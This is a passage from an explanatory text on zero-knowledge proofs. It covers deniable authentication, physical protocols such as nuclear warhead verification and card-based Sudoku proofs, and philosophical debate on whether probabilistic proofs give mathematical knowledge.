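As in Feige and Shamir's short arguments, the verifier makes the trapdoor, here the solution to a puzzle, and proves that it knows the solution. This proof contains commitments, each a hash of a value together with a random string. The verifier's program can open a commitment later only if it has queried the hash function on the committed value. The simulator therefore finds the solution among the program's queries, without rewinding, and uses it to write the prover's reply.

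### Proofs meant for one person

Suppose Alice wants Bob to know that a message comes from her, but doesn't want to give him a signature he can show to others. Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor and Amit Sahai designed a protocol for this, called deniable authentication. In a simplified version, Bob encrypts the message and a random number $r$ with Alice's public key. Alice decrypts them, checks the message, and sends back $r$. Bob is convinced because only Alice could have decrypted $r$. But he knew $r$ from the start, so he could have written the exchange himself.

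A dishonest Bob could send an encryption that someone else made, without knowing $r$, and he couldn't have produced Alice's reply himself. This resembles sending 42 in the residue protocol. In the full version, Alice therefore sends only a commitment to $r$ at first. Bob then reveals $r$ and the coin tosses he used to encrypt it, and Alice opens her commitment only after checking them.

Overlapping sessions need a further precaution. Alice accepts Bob's opening only up to a deadline, and she waits longer than that before she sends her last message. Bob therefore can't start a second session in the middle of the first, finish it, and then return to complete the first. Such nesting makes a simulator's work double with every session. The precaution works only if everyone's clock runs at roughly the same speed, and it makes each session slower.

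Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo designed proofs that don't require a conversation. In these designated-verifier proofs, Alice proves that either the claim is true or she knows Bob's secret key. Bob knows that he didn't write the proof and assumes that nobody else has his key, so he concludes that the claim is true. Anyone else has to consider that Bob may have written it.

The earlier proof with two secrets works for this if the exponent of 13 is Alice's secret, the exponent of 3 is Bob's, and a hash supplies the challenge. Bob could have produced the same records with his own secret, so forwarding the proof won't convince anyone else.

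### Watchers and sealed chips

Each of these methods can fail if a third party takes part in the proof rather than only reading the record afterwards. In the cave, someone who just stands next to the reporter shouldn't be convinced, because the reporter and Mick may have agreed on the choices. But if the onlooker secretly chooses each side and the reporter only calls it out, the onlooker is in effect the verifier. Over a network, Bob can pass Alice's messages to a judge and send back the judge's replies. Even the timed protocol doesn't prevent this if Bob and the judge are quick enough. The judge chooses $r$ and encrypts it, so Bob can't fake Alice's answer, and the judge is as convinced as Bob would have been.

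A designated-verifier proof resists this kind of relaying, because Bob could use his secret key to answer the judge himself. But someone who intercepts the proof on its way from Alice to Bob can be fairly sure that Bob didn't write it. The proof also becomes transferable if Bob can show that he doesn't know his own secret key, perhaps because the judge generated the pair of keys and gave him only the public one.

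Trusted hardware can take the judge's place. Suppose Bob buys a sealed chip that acts as the verifier, chooses its own random challenges, and signs the record with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can trust that the signed record is complete and unedited. Alice can't tell that she is talking to a chip, because its messages look like those of any other verifier. Her protocol may still meet the definition of zero knowledge, since a simulator could rewind the program that the chip runs. But Bob can't rewind a sealed chip, so he couldn't have made the signed record without Alice.

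## Can zero-knowledge proofs be made with physical objects?

People can do some zero-knowledge proofs with real objects and no computer. Scientific American's *Where's Waldo?* describes one for the children's books in which readers search crowded pictures for a man called Waldo. A reader who has found him covers the page with an opaque cloth much larger than the book, then moves the book around underneath so that nobody else knows where it lies. She then cuts a small hole that shows only Waldo's face. The other reader can see that she has found him, but not where he is on the page.

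Computing power doesn't help the other reader find Waldo, because he would have to see through a cloth rather than solve a hard problem. But he has to trust that she hasn't slipped a second picture of Waldo underneath. Physical proofs rely on assumptions about what an opponent can see, touch or swap instead of what they can compute.

### Marbles and neutrons

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited nuclear weapons mainly by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage. Inspectors would then have to check that the warheads a country hands over for dismantling are real, because the country could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. But the country won't let the inspectors see how its warheads are built.

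The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and shows only a green or a red light. The host, who owns the warhead, has to be sure the device doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector has to be sure the host hasn't rigged the light. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published an alternative in *Nature* in 2014, a zero-knowledge protocol that never records the secret measurements.

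Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups. Suppose Alice has 37 marbles in each cup and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers match without revealing them. She prepares two buckets with 63 marbles each, and Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket. He then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He would count 100 for any other matching number too, so the count doesn't reveal how many were in the cups. If the cups held 37 and 40, Alice could try to cheat by preparing buckets with 63 and 60, but half the time Bob would choose the pairing that gives 97 and 103. Her chance of passing five rounds is 1/32.

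In the inspection, a beam of fast neutrons passes through an object and hits an array of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny superheated droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the detector stores its count without any electronics. The counts behind a warhead would form an image of its inside, which the host must keep secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, give these steps for comparing a test item with a reference warhead:

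1. The two sides agree on a number $N_{\max}$, such as the count a detector would reach with nothing in the beam.
2. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions she wants to use.
3. Out of her sight, the host prepares two detectors for each position and preloads them with the complement of the count he expects. If $N_{\max}$ is 1,000 and he expects 620 bubbles, he preloads 380.
4. The inspector decides which detector of each pair goes behind the reference and which behind the test item.
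5. After exposing both objects to the beam, they count the bubbles. If the objects match and the host was honest, every detector shows about 1,000.

A host with a fake could preload one detector of each pair for the fake and the other for the reference. If the two objects give clearly different counts at ten positions, the host would escape detection only if the inspector happened to assign the detectors as the host planned at all ten, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

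The preload has to be noisy. A count that averages 620 typically varies by about $\sqrt{620}$, or 25. If the host preloaded exactly 380 bubbles every time, the totals would average 1,000 but vary by only 25, instead of the 32 normal for a count of 1,000. With enough measurements, an inspector could infer the 620 from the smaller variation. The host can avoid this by preloading the detectors with a neutron beam, which produces the same kind of noise, called Poisson noise. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is another Poisson count, so the totals then vary by 32 regardless of the object.

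An earlier version by the same three researchers, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, used random preloads and a hypothetical detector that counts modulo 8, so a detector preloaded with 5 that registers 4 more would show 1. The pattern behind each object looks random, but the inspector can subtract one pattern from the other to see whether the objects match. The later version works with existing detectors.

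### Catching simulated cheats

Glaser and colleagues simulated an inspection of the British Test Object, a non-nuclear ball 18.9 cm across that weapons scientists use to calibrate imaging systems. It contains rings of several materials, including 7.75 kg of tungsten. In the simulated fake, lead replaced all the tungsten. With $N_{\max}$ at 1,000 and an alarm set off by 5 per cent of genuine items, 60 to 65 of the array's 367 detectors were enough to catch the fake more than 99 per cent of the time. The inspector would retest any item that set off the alarm.

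Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In a 2014 workshop paper, Sébastien Philippe and others replaced only 7 per cent of the tungsten and estimated that detecting this with 95 per cent probability could take a count of 32,000 (Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*). A larger count helps because noise falls from about 3.2 per cent of a count of 1,000 to about 0.6 per cent of a count of 32,000.

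A host may also want to pass off several fakes at once. Suppose there are $n$ objects, including the reference, and the inspector assigns $n$ preloaded sets to them at random. If five out of ten objects are fakes, and five of the sets suit them, the chance that every set lands on the right kind of object is only 1 in 252. The host does best with either a single fake or all fakes except the reference, because then only one set has to land in the right place. Let $\beta$ be the largest chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. His chance of escaping is then at most

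$$\frac1n+\beta\left(1-\frac1n\right),$$

which is 19 per cent for ten objects and $\beta=0.1$. Repeating the test lowers it further.

### Seven detectors and some metal cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method with a real neutron beam in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood stood in for the warhead, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. They first measured the reference pattern and preloaded the detectors to match. Then they tested an identical pattern and four altered ones, ten times each. Adding up the counts gave an effective $N_{\max}$ of 1,191.

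For each pattern, they calculated $T$ by squaring each detector's deviation from $N_{\max}$, dividing by the variance expected from noise, and adding the seven results. An identical object should give a $T$ of about 7 on average. $P$ is the probability that an identical object would give a $T$ at least as large as the one measured.

| Inspected pattern | $T$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
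| Left and right swapped | 453.35 | below $10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | below $10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | $3\times10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The first three fakes are unmistakable. The last would fail an inspection that rejects 5 per cent of genuine items, but it would pass one that rejects only 1 per cent. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for changes of this size. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but doesn't show how well the method would detect a carefully made fake warhead.

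### An empty beam as simulator

The inspector can simulate an honest inspection using only an empty neutron beam. Fresh detectors placed in it reach $N_{\max}$, with the same noise as in a real inspection. She could also simulate the counts on a computer by drawing random numbers from a Poisson distribution with mean $N_{\max}$. She therefore learns nothing from the counts because, as Philippe and colleagues put it, she could have sampled them beforehand.

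*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) defines zero-knowledge for physical proofs. A proof is perfectly zero-knowledge if any two secrets that satisfy the claim lead to observations with the same distribution, and statistically zero-knowledge if the distributions are statistically indistinguishable. Neither definition limits the inspector's computing power. Comparing two secrets gives only witness indistinguishability for digital proofs, but it is enough for zero-knowledge here because having no objects at all also satisfies the claim that the objects are identical.

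It is hard to be sure that the inspector sees only the bubble count. If she could tell old bubbles from new ones, she could work out the preload and, from that, the design. The host must therefore make sure that bubbles don't visibly age and that she can't measure any radioactivity the neutrons leave in the detectors. A mathematical definition can list what the verifier receives, but a physical object may carry information that nobody thought of. For example, the researchers considered zirconium detectors, which store the count as radioactivity. *Zero Knowledge Warhead Verification* (2014) reports that they also found a second radioactive isotope, and that preserving zero knowledge would require a special way of preloading. This is presumably because the two isotopes decay at different rates, so their proportions would show how much of the activity was there before the inspection.

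Philippe and colleagues also assume that the inspector follows the rules, since she does everything in full view of the host. Their protocol is therefore honest-verifier zero knowledge, with guards to make sure the inspector complies.

### When an honest host makes a mistake

As with any zero-knowledge proof, the guarantee of secrecy covers only true claims. If the item is a fake, the final image isn't flat and may reveal part of the real design. John Finney of University College London told Physics World that this is an advantage, because it discourages cheating.

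However, an honest host runs the same risk if something goes wrong. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes how a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, examined the *Nature* protocol. If the beam never switched on, the detectors would show the entire preload. If the warhead stood slightly to one side, its edges would appear as lines of high and low counts. An error too small to notice in one inspection could still show up if the inspector kept and averaged the results of many.

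Cryptographers can usually repeat a failed round easily, but the panel expected a neutron measurement to take tens of minutes to hours, and thought more than a few dozen per object were unlikely to be feasible. It suggested mixing up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, which removes the image but still shows whether any count is wrong. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) proposes a physical commitment in which the two sides photograph the detectors but don't develop the film. The host checks the detectors in private and, if he finds no trace of an image, releases them for the inspector to count the bubbles and compare them with the photographs. This protects the host from accidental leaks. But he could also withhold results to hide a fake's failure, so the inspector would have to treat a refusal as a failed test.

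The panel also pointed out that treaties may need the opposite of deniability, because both the host and the inspector may want to convince other countries that the inspection was genuine.

### Telling isotopes apart

A beam of fast neutrons shows where the heavy material is but is poor at telling one isotope from another. A host could therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with less valuable reactor-grade plutonium in the same shape. Glaser and Goldston suggest a second test with slower neutrons, at about 300 keV instead of 14 MeV. They simulated this test at an $N_{\max}$ of 10,000, comparing a plutonium ball that was 93.7 per cent plutonium-239 with one that was 81.2 per cent.

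In 2016, *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT, proposed a different approach. Each isotope absorbs and re-emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A beam of gamma rays passes through the warhead, which removes some of the rays at those energies, and then hits a foil containing the same isotopes. The detectors measure only the rays that the foil re-emits, whose intensity depends on how much of each isotope is in the warhead and the foil. Only the host knows what is in the foil, so the inspector can't work out what is in the warhead from this measurement. But if she tests two warheads with the same foil, she can still see whether the results match.

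In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance* (2017), Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested this on stand-ins for warheads, made of depleted uranium between layers of plastic. Lead replaced half the uranium in one fake and all of it in the rest. The lead sheets were thick enough to match the mass per unit area of the uranium they replaced to within 1 per cent. They report that the method can distinguish real from fake with high confidence in a realistic measuring time.

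Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol isn't zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a whole spectrum that depends on the warhead and that an empty beam wouldn't reproduce. Measuring from several angles makes it harder to build a fake, but also gives the inspector more equations for working out what the warhead contains. The host can respond by using a different foil for each angle, or by adding plates of warhead material in secret amounts, so that the inspector could at most learn the combined amount in the warhead and plates.

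A related MIT method uses slower neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) reports simulations of the method. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports an experiment with a simple encrypting filter, a single-pixel detector and three viewing angles.

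These methods are still at the research stage. In *Zero-Knowlege Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties*, Goldston (2024) lists fast neutrons, slow neutrons and gamma rays among the approaches under study in a US project involving several laboratories. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose a digital system that uses commitments and short one-message arguments to track warheads without intrusive inspections. The system could show that a country's declarations comply with a treaty's limits, but no calculation on declared data can establish that a particular container holds a warhead.

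### Who vouches for the reference?

All the comparison methods prove only that objects match. The Sandia panel pointed out that a set of empty containers would pass. This limitation arises because the simulator can reproduce a passing result with only an empty beam. The inspector therefore needs at least one object that she has other reasons to believe is a real warhead.

The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead, without warning, from a missile that the inspector picks at random. A country that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own defence. In Goldston's version, the inspector chooses several warheads from active deployment, the host chooses others from storage, and the test has to show that they are all identical. The host would then have to deploy many fakes in advance to have a good chance of fooling the inspector. Confidence in the reference warhead therefore depends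 on a judgement about what a country would risk, which no measurement can replace.

Both sides must then guard the reference warhead between inspections, or the host could swap it. Vavrek and colleagues leave open how to establish that a reference is authentic, because the answer depends on classified details of how a country handles its warheads.

### Trusting the equipment

Electronic equipment is hard to trust because someone can alter a chip without visibly changing its wiring. After a conventional test, the inspector usually can't examine the equipment, since it may contain secret data. Bubble detectors are simpler, and after a successful test they hold nothing secret. The inspector can choose which detectors to use from a larger batch, take some of the others home to test, and later have the used ones cleared and exposed again to check that they still work. Each side measures the beam's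 strength with its own instrument.

The inspector also wants to see the system reject a fake, because a rigged system might pass everything. But a failed test may reveal the preload. The Sandia panel suggested she could bring an object that should fail, though it did not resolve how to show her the failure without revealing the preload.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser describe a way to use electronics. The inspector supplies a device that outputs only "pass" or "fail". The host runs it inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals and commits to the results without showing them to her. He then keeps the device, so it can't carry secrets out to her, and may take it apart. Once he is satisfied that it did only what it was supposed to do, he reveals the results.

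### A Sudoku proof with cards

Card protocols need far simpler equipment. In 2007 Ronen Gradwohl, Moni Naor, Benny Pinkas and Guy Rothblum published *Cryptographic and Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for Solutions of Sudoku Puzzles*, which describes how someone can prove with cards that they know the solution to a Sudoku. A Sudoku is a 9-by-9 grid, with some numbers already filled in, in which every row, column and 3-by-3 block must contain each number from 1 to 9 once.

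1. The prover puts three cards on each of the 81 cells, all with the number that belongs there. The cards lie face up on cells whose numbers are given and face down on the others.
2. For each cell, the verifier chooses at random which card goes to the row, which to the column and which to the block.
3. The prover gathers the 243 cards into 27 packets, one for each row, column and block, shuffles each packet face down, and hands them over.
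4. The verifier checks that every packet contains the numbers 1 to 9.

If the three cards on every cell agree, the packets pass only if the numbers solve the puzzle. A cheater therefore has to put different cards on some cell, say two 4s and a 7, and hope that the 7 goes to the row, where a 7 is missing. This has a 1/3 chance of happening. One such cell is never enough, because the other 80 cells would have to be one 7 short when counted by rows but one 4 short when counted by columns, which is impossible if the cards on each of them match. The cheater has to get lucky on at least two cells, so the chance of escaping detection is at most 1/9. After ten runs, it is below one in 3 billion.

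The verifier sees 27 packets, each containing the numbers 1 to 9 in random order, which reveals nothing about the grid. A simulator can imitate this by putting arbitrary cards on the cells, then swapping the packets for ones that each contain 1 to 9 before handing them over. A real prover can't make that swap in front of an attentive verifier. The swap plays the same role here as rewinding does in digital proofs. Security depends on identical card backs, honest shuffling and a verifier who watches closely.

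Gradwohl and colleagues could also remove the chance of error, but only with special cards, such as scratch-off cards. In 2018 Tatsuya Sasaki, Takaaki Mizuki and Hideaki Sone did it with ordinary cards. The prover puts just one card on each cell. To check a row, the two sides pair its nine cards with face-down marker cards numbered 1 to 9. They put each pair in an envelope, shuffle the envelopes, and turn over only the Sudoku cards, which should show each number once. Then they turn these face down again, put the pairs back in envelopes, reshuffle, and turn over only the markers, which show where each card belongs. The second shuffle prevents anyone from connecting a number with its position.

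The same card is used to check its row, its column and its block, so a prover without a solution always fails. When the parties can only exchange messages, a zero-knowledge proof needs some chance of error unless the verifier could have settled the claim alone. Cards avoid this limit because a face-down card hides its number from any amount of computing power and also keeps the number from being changed, and no message can do both. A fair shuffle also produces an order that neither side knows.

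The protocol uses 90 cards, 81 for the grid and nine markers, but it needs so many copies of each number that players would have to buy nine identical decks. In 2021 Suthee Ruangwises published a version that needs only two standard decks.

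## Does a zero-knowledge proof give mathematical knowledge?

Someone without a solution has less than one chance in 3 billion of passing ten runs of the card-based Sudoku proof. A verifier who watches all ten can be very sure that the puzzle has a solution, but a mathematics journal wouldn't accept his report as a proof. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether mathematicians have a good reason to refuse evidence of this kind. Most of the debate is about a simpler example, a probabilistic test for prime numbers.

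### Nearly certain primes

Michael Rabin published the test in 1980, building on work by Gary Miller. To test a number $n$, we pick $k$ smaller numbers at random and check whether any of them is a witness that $n$ is composite. For $n=91$, a smaller number $b$ is a witness unless $b^{45}$ leaves remainder 1 or 90 when divided by 91. The exponent is half of 90, and for some $n$ the condition has more parts. Since $2^{45}$ leaves remainder 57, 2 is a witness, so 91 isn't prime.

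A prime has no such witnesses. Rabin proved that if $n$ is composite and greater than 4, more than three quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses, so the chance of missing them all with $k$ random picks is below $1/4^k$. With 50 picks, this is less than one in $10^{30}$.

Mathematicians will use primes found this way for encryption, but they add a number to the list of largest known primes only if it has a deductive proof. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looked for an epistemic goal that would satisfactorily explain the difference and found none.

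Certainty doesn't explain it, because deductive proofs can be wrong. Mathematicians took 11 years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture. Two groups of topologists once claimed to have proved contradictory results, and nobody could find a mistake in either proof.

Reliability doesn't explain it either. One can prove that $n$ is prime by dividing it by every number up to $\sqrt n$, and mathematicians accept this method however many divisions it takes. Fallis argues that Rabin's test can be more reliable, because it needs far fewer calculations and so gives fewer chances for a mistake. Single mistakes can also matter more in the division method. If $n$ is the product of two different primes, one wrong division can hide its only prime factor below $\sqrt n$, whereas Rabin's test goes wrong only if every witness among the 50 picks is missed.

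The wish for understanding can't be what separates the two methods either, since a long list of failed divisions hardly explains why a number is prime. A deductive proof does guarantee its conclusion if it contains no mistakes. Fallis grants that wanting this guarantee would explain the practice, but he had hoped to find a benefit that mathematicians actually get, and they do make mistakes.

Fallis's arguments apply equally well to zero-knowledge proofs. Suppose that in 1986 someone had found a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and used Blum's protocol to convince other mathematicians that it existed. The mathematicians could have made their chance of being fooled far smaller than the chance that a long published proof contains an unnoticed error. By Fallis's standards, there seems to be no reason they shouldn't then have called the theorem proved.

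### Checking without trust

In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) concedes all of Fallis's points and proposes transferability as a goal that Fallis hadn't considered. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. The expert may have to fill some gaps, but doesn't have to know how the author came up with the steps or whether the author is honest.

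Rabin's test fails this condition. Suppose an author reports that she tested 91 with the numbers 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17 and found no witness. Her calculations are all correct. For example, $9^3 = 729$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91, so $9^{45}$ does too. But 91 has 18 non-witnesses, and she picked five of them on purpose. If she had picked five numbers at random, the chance of finding no witness would have been 1 in 3,125. The author knows how she chose the numbers, but her readers have to take her word for it.

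She could instead take the numbers from a public list, such as the digits of $\pi$. Easwaran replies that if her theorem only requires some member of a large set to be prime, she might then choose $n$ to suit the list. Cryptographers would suggest computing the test numbers from a hash of $n$, as in the Fiat–Shamir method. With 50 test numbers, a dishonest author would have to try about $10^{30}$ composite numbers before one passed, so readers would have to trust the hash function but not the author.

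Easwaran describes transferability as a virtue of communities. It gives no advantage to a mathematician working alone, but it lets a community keep checking what its members believe. If every published proof is transferable, nobody needs special authority, and later mathematicians with stricter standards can find old mistakes. Mathematicians still learn many results by hearsay. In a comment on the blog post *Deductive proofs*, Easwaran explains that transferability only ensures that hearsay isn't essential to any result the community accepts. His main claim is about what mathematicians do, and he leaves open whether they should insist on transferability.

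In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier makes the random choices and so doesn't have to trust the prover. The blog post traces deductive proof back to debates in which one speaker tried to establish a conclusion and an opponent tried to block it. A written proof no longer needs a live opponent, but an interactive proof has one again in the verifier. People who read the record afterwards, however, have to trust the verifier, who could have forged it.

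### Running the test again

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that Easwaran's condition is too strict even for ordinary proofs. A paper may state without comment that 3/10 is less than 4/13. One reader might check this by comparing 39 with 40, another by working out the decimals. Readers of the same proof often reach its conclusion by different steps, and nobody objects. The author of a randomised argument can likewise write that $2^{6{,}972{,}593}-1$ is prime, as readers can confirm by running Rabin's test for as long as they like. Jackson treats the numbers she used herself as a historical detail, not part of the mathematics.

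Easwaran anticipated this suggestion. He accepts that readers can repeat the test, but says they produce new evidence instead of receiving the author's proof. Jackson thinks this begs the question, because if authors may use randomised arguments, to adopt a definition that allows readers only deduction is to presuppose that deduction is better. Jackson seems to be right that readers of a primality test don't have to rely on anyone's authority, which was the point of asking for transferability. Easwaran can still distinguish repeating a test from following an argument, but the distinction needs a different justification.

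This defence doesn't work for a live zero-knowledge proof. A reader can repeat Rabin's test with only $n$ and some random numbers, but repeating Blum's protocol for Hamiltonian tours also requires the prover. The simulator can't replace the prover, because it also produces accepting records for graphs that have no tour.

Zero-knowledge proofs can't avoid this difference, except for claims that are easy to test. If readers can efficiently test a claim themselves, the prover can stay silent and let the verifier run the test. This counts as a trivial zero-knowledge proof, and Rabin's test is an example. When a zero-knowledge proof establishes something readers couldn't have tested alone, they can't repeat the proof without the prover.

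However, readers who need the prover don't have to trust the prover if the prover will meet anyone who asks, because each reader can choose fresh challenges. Further sessions take the prover's time but reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement, since a proof that is zero-knowledge with auxiliary input stays so when repeated in sequence. Easwaran notes that scientists publish some experiments that others can't easily repeat, such as those that destroyed a meteorite or needed the Hubble Space Telescope. Similarly, readers can run new sessions with a prover only while the prover is alive and willing to meet them.

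In 2011 Fallis agreed that the community's goals matter, but argued that the goals served by transferability don't explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. A community could, for instance, accept such results under a separate label and remove the label when someone finds a deductive proof. The same policy would be riskier for zero-knowledge proofs, because a theorem confirmed only by interacting with one prover may become impossible to check, whereas anyone can check a result confirmed by Rabin's test.

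### Lottery tickets

Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, raises an objection that doesn't involve other people. Most epistemologists hold that someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know, before the draw, that it will lose, however many tickets there are. If she knew, she could flatly assert that it will lose, and it would be hard to explain why she keeps it. The same judgement applies even if the lottery will probably have no winner.

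Hamami compares Rabin's test to drawing balls from an urn. We know that either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. After drawing 50 white balls, with replacement, we are practically certain that all are white. If this counted as knowledge, we would also know, by deduction, that the next ball won't be black. But our only evidence is that 50 other draws were white, which is the kind of evidence the ticket holder has. Similarly, someone who knew from Rabin's test that $n$ is prime could deduce that no untested number is a witness.

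Easwaran had pointed out a difference between such tests and lotteries. A prime always passes Rabin's test and a composite number almost never does, whereas a ticket holder has the same evidence whether or not her ticket will win. Hamami answers that the test isn't sensitive in this way to facts about the untested numbers. If one of them were a witness, the person running the test would still believe that it wasn't.

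The argument also applies to the isomorphism protocol. In each of forty rounds, the verifier asks about one of two graphs and receives a correct renaming. If the graphs are isomorphic, the request the verifier didn't make also had a correct answer. A verifier that knew the graphs were isomorphic could therefore deduce that none of the forty requests it didn't make would have exposed the prover. But its only evidence for this is the answers to the forty requests it did make.

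In the colouring protocol, the verifier can't draw the corresponding conclusion about the unopened boxes, because the prover may have filled them badly even if the graph has a proper colouring. But a verifier who knew that the graph is three-colourable could deduce that this wasn't one of the rare sessions in which a false claim passes. Hamami thinks it absurd that anyone could learn this just from running the test.

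Philosophers disagree about why lottery beliefs are not knowledge. Hamami considers Sharon Ryan's diagnosis, among others, that the ticket holder also has evidence against her belief, since she knows that some ticket will or may win. The user of Rabin's test likewise knows that it sometimes errs. But mathematicians also know that some published proofs are wrong, so this diagnosis could rule out much ordinary mathematical knowledge. Martin Smith's diagnosis, which depends on whether an error would need explaining, fits better. If a published proof turned out to be wrong, there would be a mistake for someone to find, but if a number that passed Rabin's test turned out to be composite, nothing would need explaining, since everyone knew that bad luck was possible.

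Even if Hamami is right, the verifier loses little. He allows that a probabilistic proof may justify belief in a claim and that it gives knowledge that the claim is very probably true. This is all a server needs when a user logs in.

### Flawed proofs and hidden ones

Mathematicians often accept proofs that contain real mistakes. D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* gives Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture as an example. His papers contained some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. Others repaired these using methods he had introduced, and he still got the credit. Referees compare a proof's outline with what they already know and look closely at the parts that seem surprising, but they rarely check every line.

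The steps of a proof that needs serious repairs can't convince an expert on their own, which is a problem for Easwaran's account. D'Alessandro responds by dividing transferability into two parts. Mathematicians require that competent readers be able to examine each step, which he calls evaluability, but not that every step be faultless. The outline must be right, and other experts must be able to repair the rest. Probabilistic proofs still aren't evaluable, because readers can't examine the choices they depend on.

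A zero-knowledge proof of a theorem requires a level of accuracy that mathematicians are willing to do without, and it hides the steps that they want to examine. The hidden witness has to be a complete formal proof, and if one line doesn't follow, the prover will almost certainly fail. Perelman could not have used the colouring protocol on his papers as they stood, although experts could see that the argument was essentially sound. When a prover fails, the verifier can't tell whether the proof was hopeless or had an easily fixed slip.

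### Separating the objections

In *Challenging epistemology* (2008), Justin Bledin considered what zero-knowledge proofs could teach philosophers of mathematics. One supposed lesson is that a theory of mathematical knowledge must make room for interaction and probabilistic evidence. Another is that a proof is whatever can persuade. Bledin concluded that zero-knowledge proofs are not mathematical proofs and that the supposed lessons are either old or misleading.

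*Epistemic Lessons from Computer Science*, an earlier draft (Bledin 2007), illustrates zero-knowledge proofs with a cat that wants to convince a mouse that a path connects the two gates of a maze. The cat repeatedly drops the mouse at a random spot and leads it to whichever gate the mouse names, so the mouse remembers only walks like those it could have taken alone.

Bledin seems right that persuasion isn't enough, since the word of a trusted expert also persuades. But calling the lessons old overlooks that the designer of a zero-knowledge proof deliberately ensures that what the verifier takes away won't serve as a proof for others. Readers of a primality test may not see the author's random choices, but nobody designed the test to hide them.

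Four features of a live zero-knowledge proof might disqualify it as a source of mathematical knowledge: the remaining chance of error, the reliance on someone's private random choices, the lack of a lasting record, and the absence of visible steps. Looking at kinds of evidence that have only some of these features makes them easier to tell apart. The table is written from the point of view of a reader who wasn't present.

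| Evidence | Can mislead even if nobody makes a mistake | Relies on private random choices | Readers can check it without the author | Shows the reasoning for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published deductive proof | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report of Rabin's test | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running it again | No |
| Live zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudoku proof with cards, 2018 version | No | No | No | No |
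| Fiat–Shamir proof | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ilango's one-message proof | No | No | Yes | No |

Hamami's objection depends on the remaining chance that a cheating prover succeeds, so it doesn't apply to the 2018 card protocol, in which a prover without a solution always fails. It still applies to a Fiat–Shamir proof, even though anyone can check one, because a cheating prover may happen to get a hash that lets the proof pass.

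The worry about cherry-picked numbers depends on private random choices. Berry's objection in *Should Mathematicians Play Dice?* may depend on them too. It requires every concept in a good mathematical argument to have clear defining conditions. Probability theory defines randomness exactly, but no definition settles whether a particular coin or computer has produced random choices. Jackson also says that no mathematical argument could establish this, though he concludes that readers should make their own choices. Using a hash removes the private choices but requires an unproved assumption about the hash function.

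Easwaran's concern that a community be able to keep checking its results applies when a proof leaves no lasting record. Live zero-knowledge proofs do worse on this count than primality tests, because readers can rerun a primality test alone, while repeating a live zero-knowledge proof requires the prover. The 2018 card protocol has no chance of error but shares this weakness, since people who weren't at the table have only the verifier's word.

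Another of Easwaran's distinctions, like D'Alessandro's requirement of evaluability, concerns visible steps. One of Fallis's examples uses DNA to test whether a graph has a Hamiltonian path. A chemist makes strands that represent the vertices and edges, lets them join up in a test tube, and looks for a strand that contains every vertex once. If there is none, the graph very probably has no such path. Easwaran says this gives evidence but not an argument, because the steps in the tube are chemical processes that don't correspond to inferences. By contrast, if a long computer proof consists of valid inferences, a mathematician can check any part of it.

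It isn't obvious which side of this line Ilango's one-message proof falls on. With his concrete candidate for the hard formulas, its verifier never accepts a false claim, provided that ZFC together with the statement "ZFC is consistent" is consistent. A reader who accepts this assumption can check the message by calculation and deduce the claim from the theorem that the verifier is sound. Any expert can then examine every inference, and none depends on the author's honesty or on luck. Such a proof seems transferable by Easwaran's definition, and Hamami's objection doesn't apply to it.

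So if Ilango's assumptions hold, a proof can meet the strictest of these standards for mathematical knowledge without helping readers find the witness. They could follow every step of the verification and still not know why the theorem is true.

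## What is missing when we know that a claim is true but not why?

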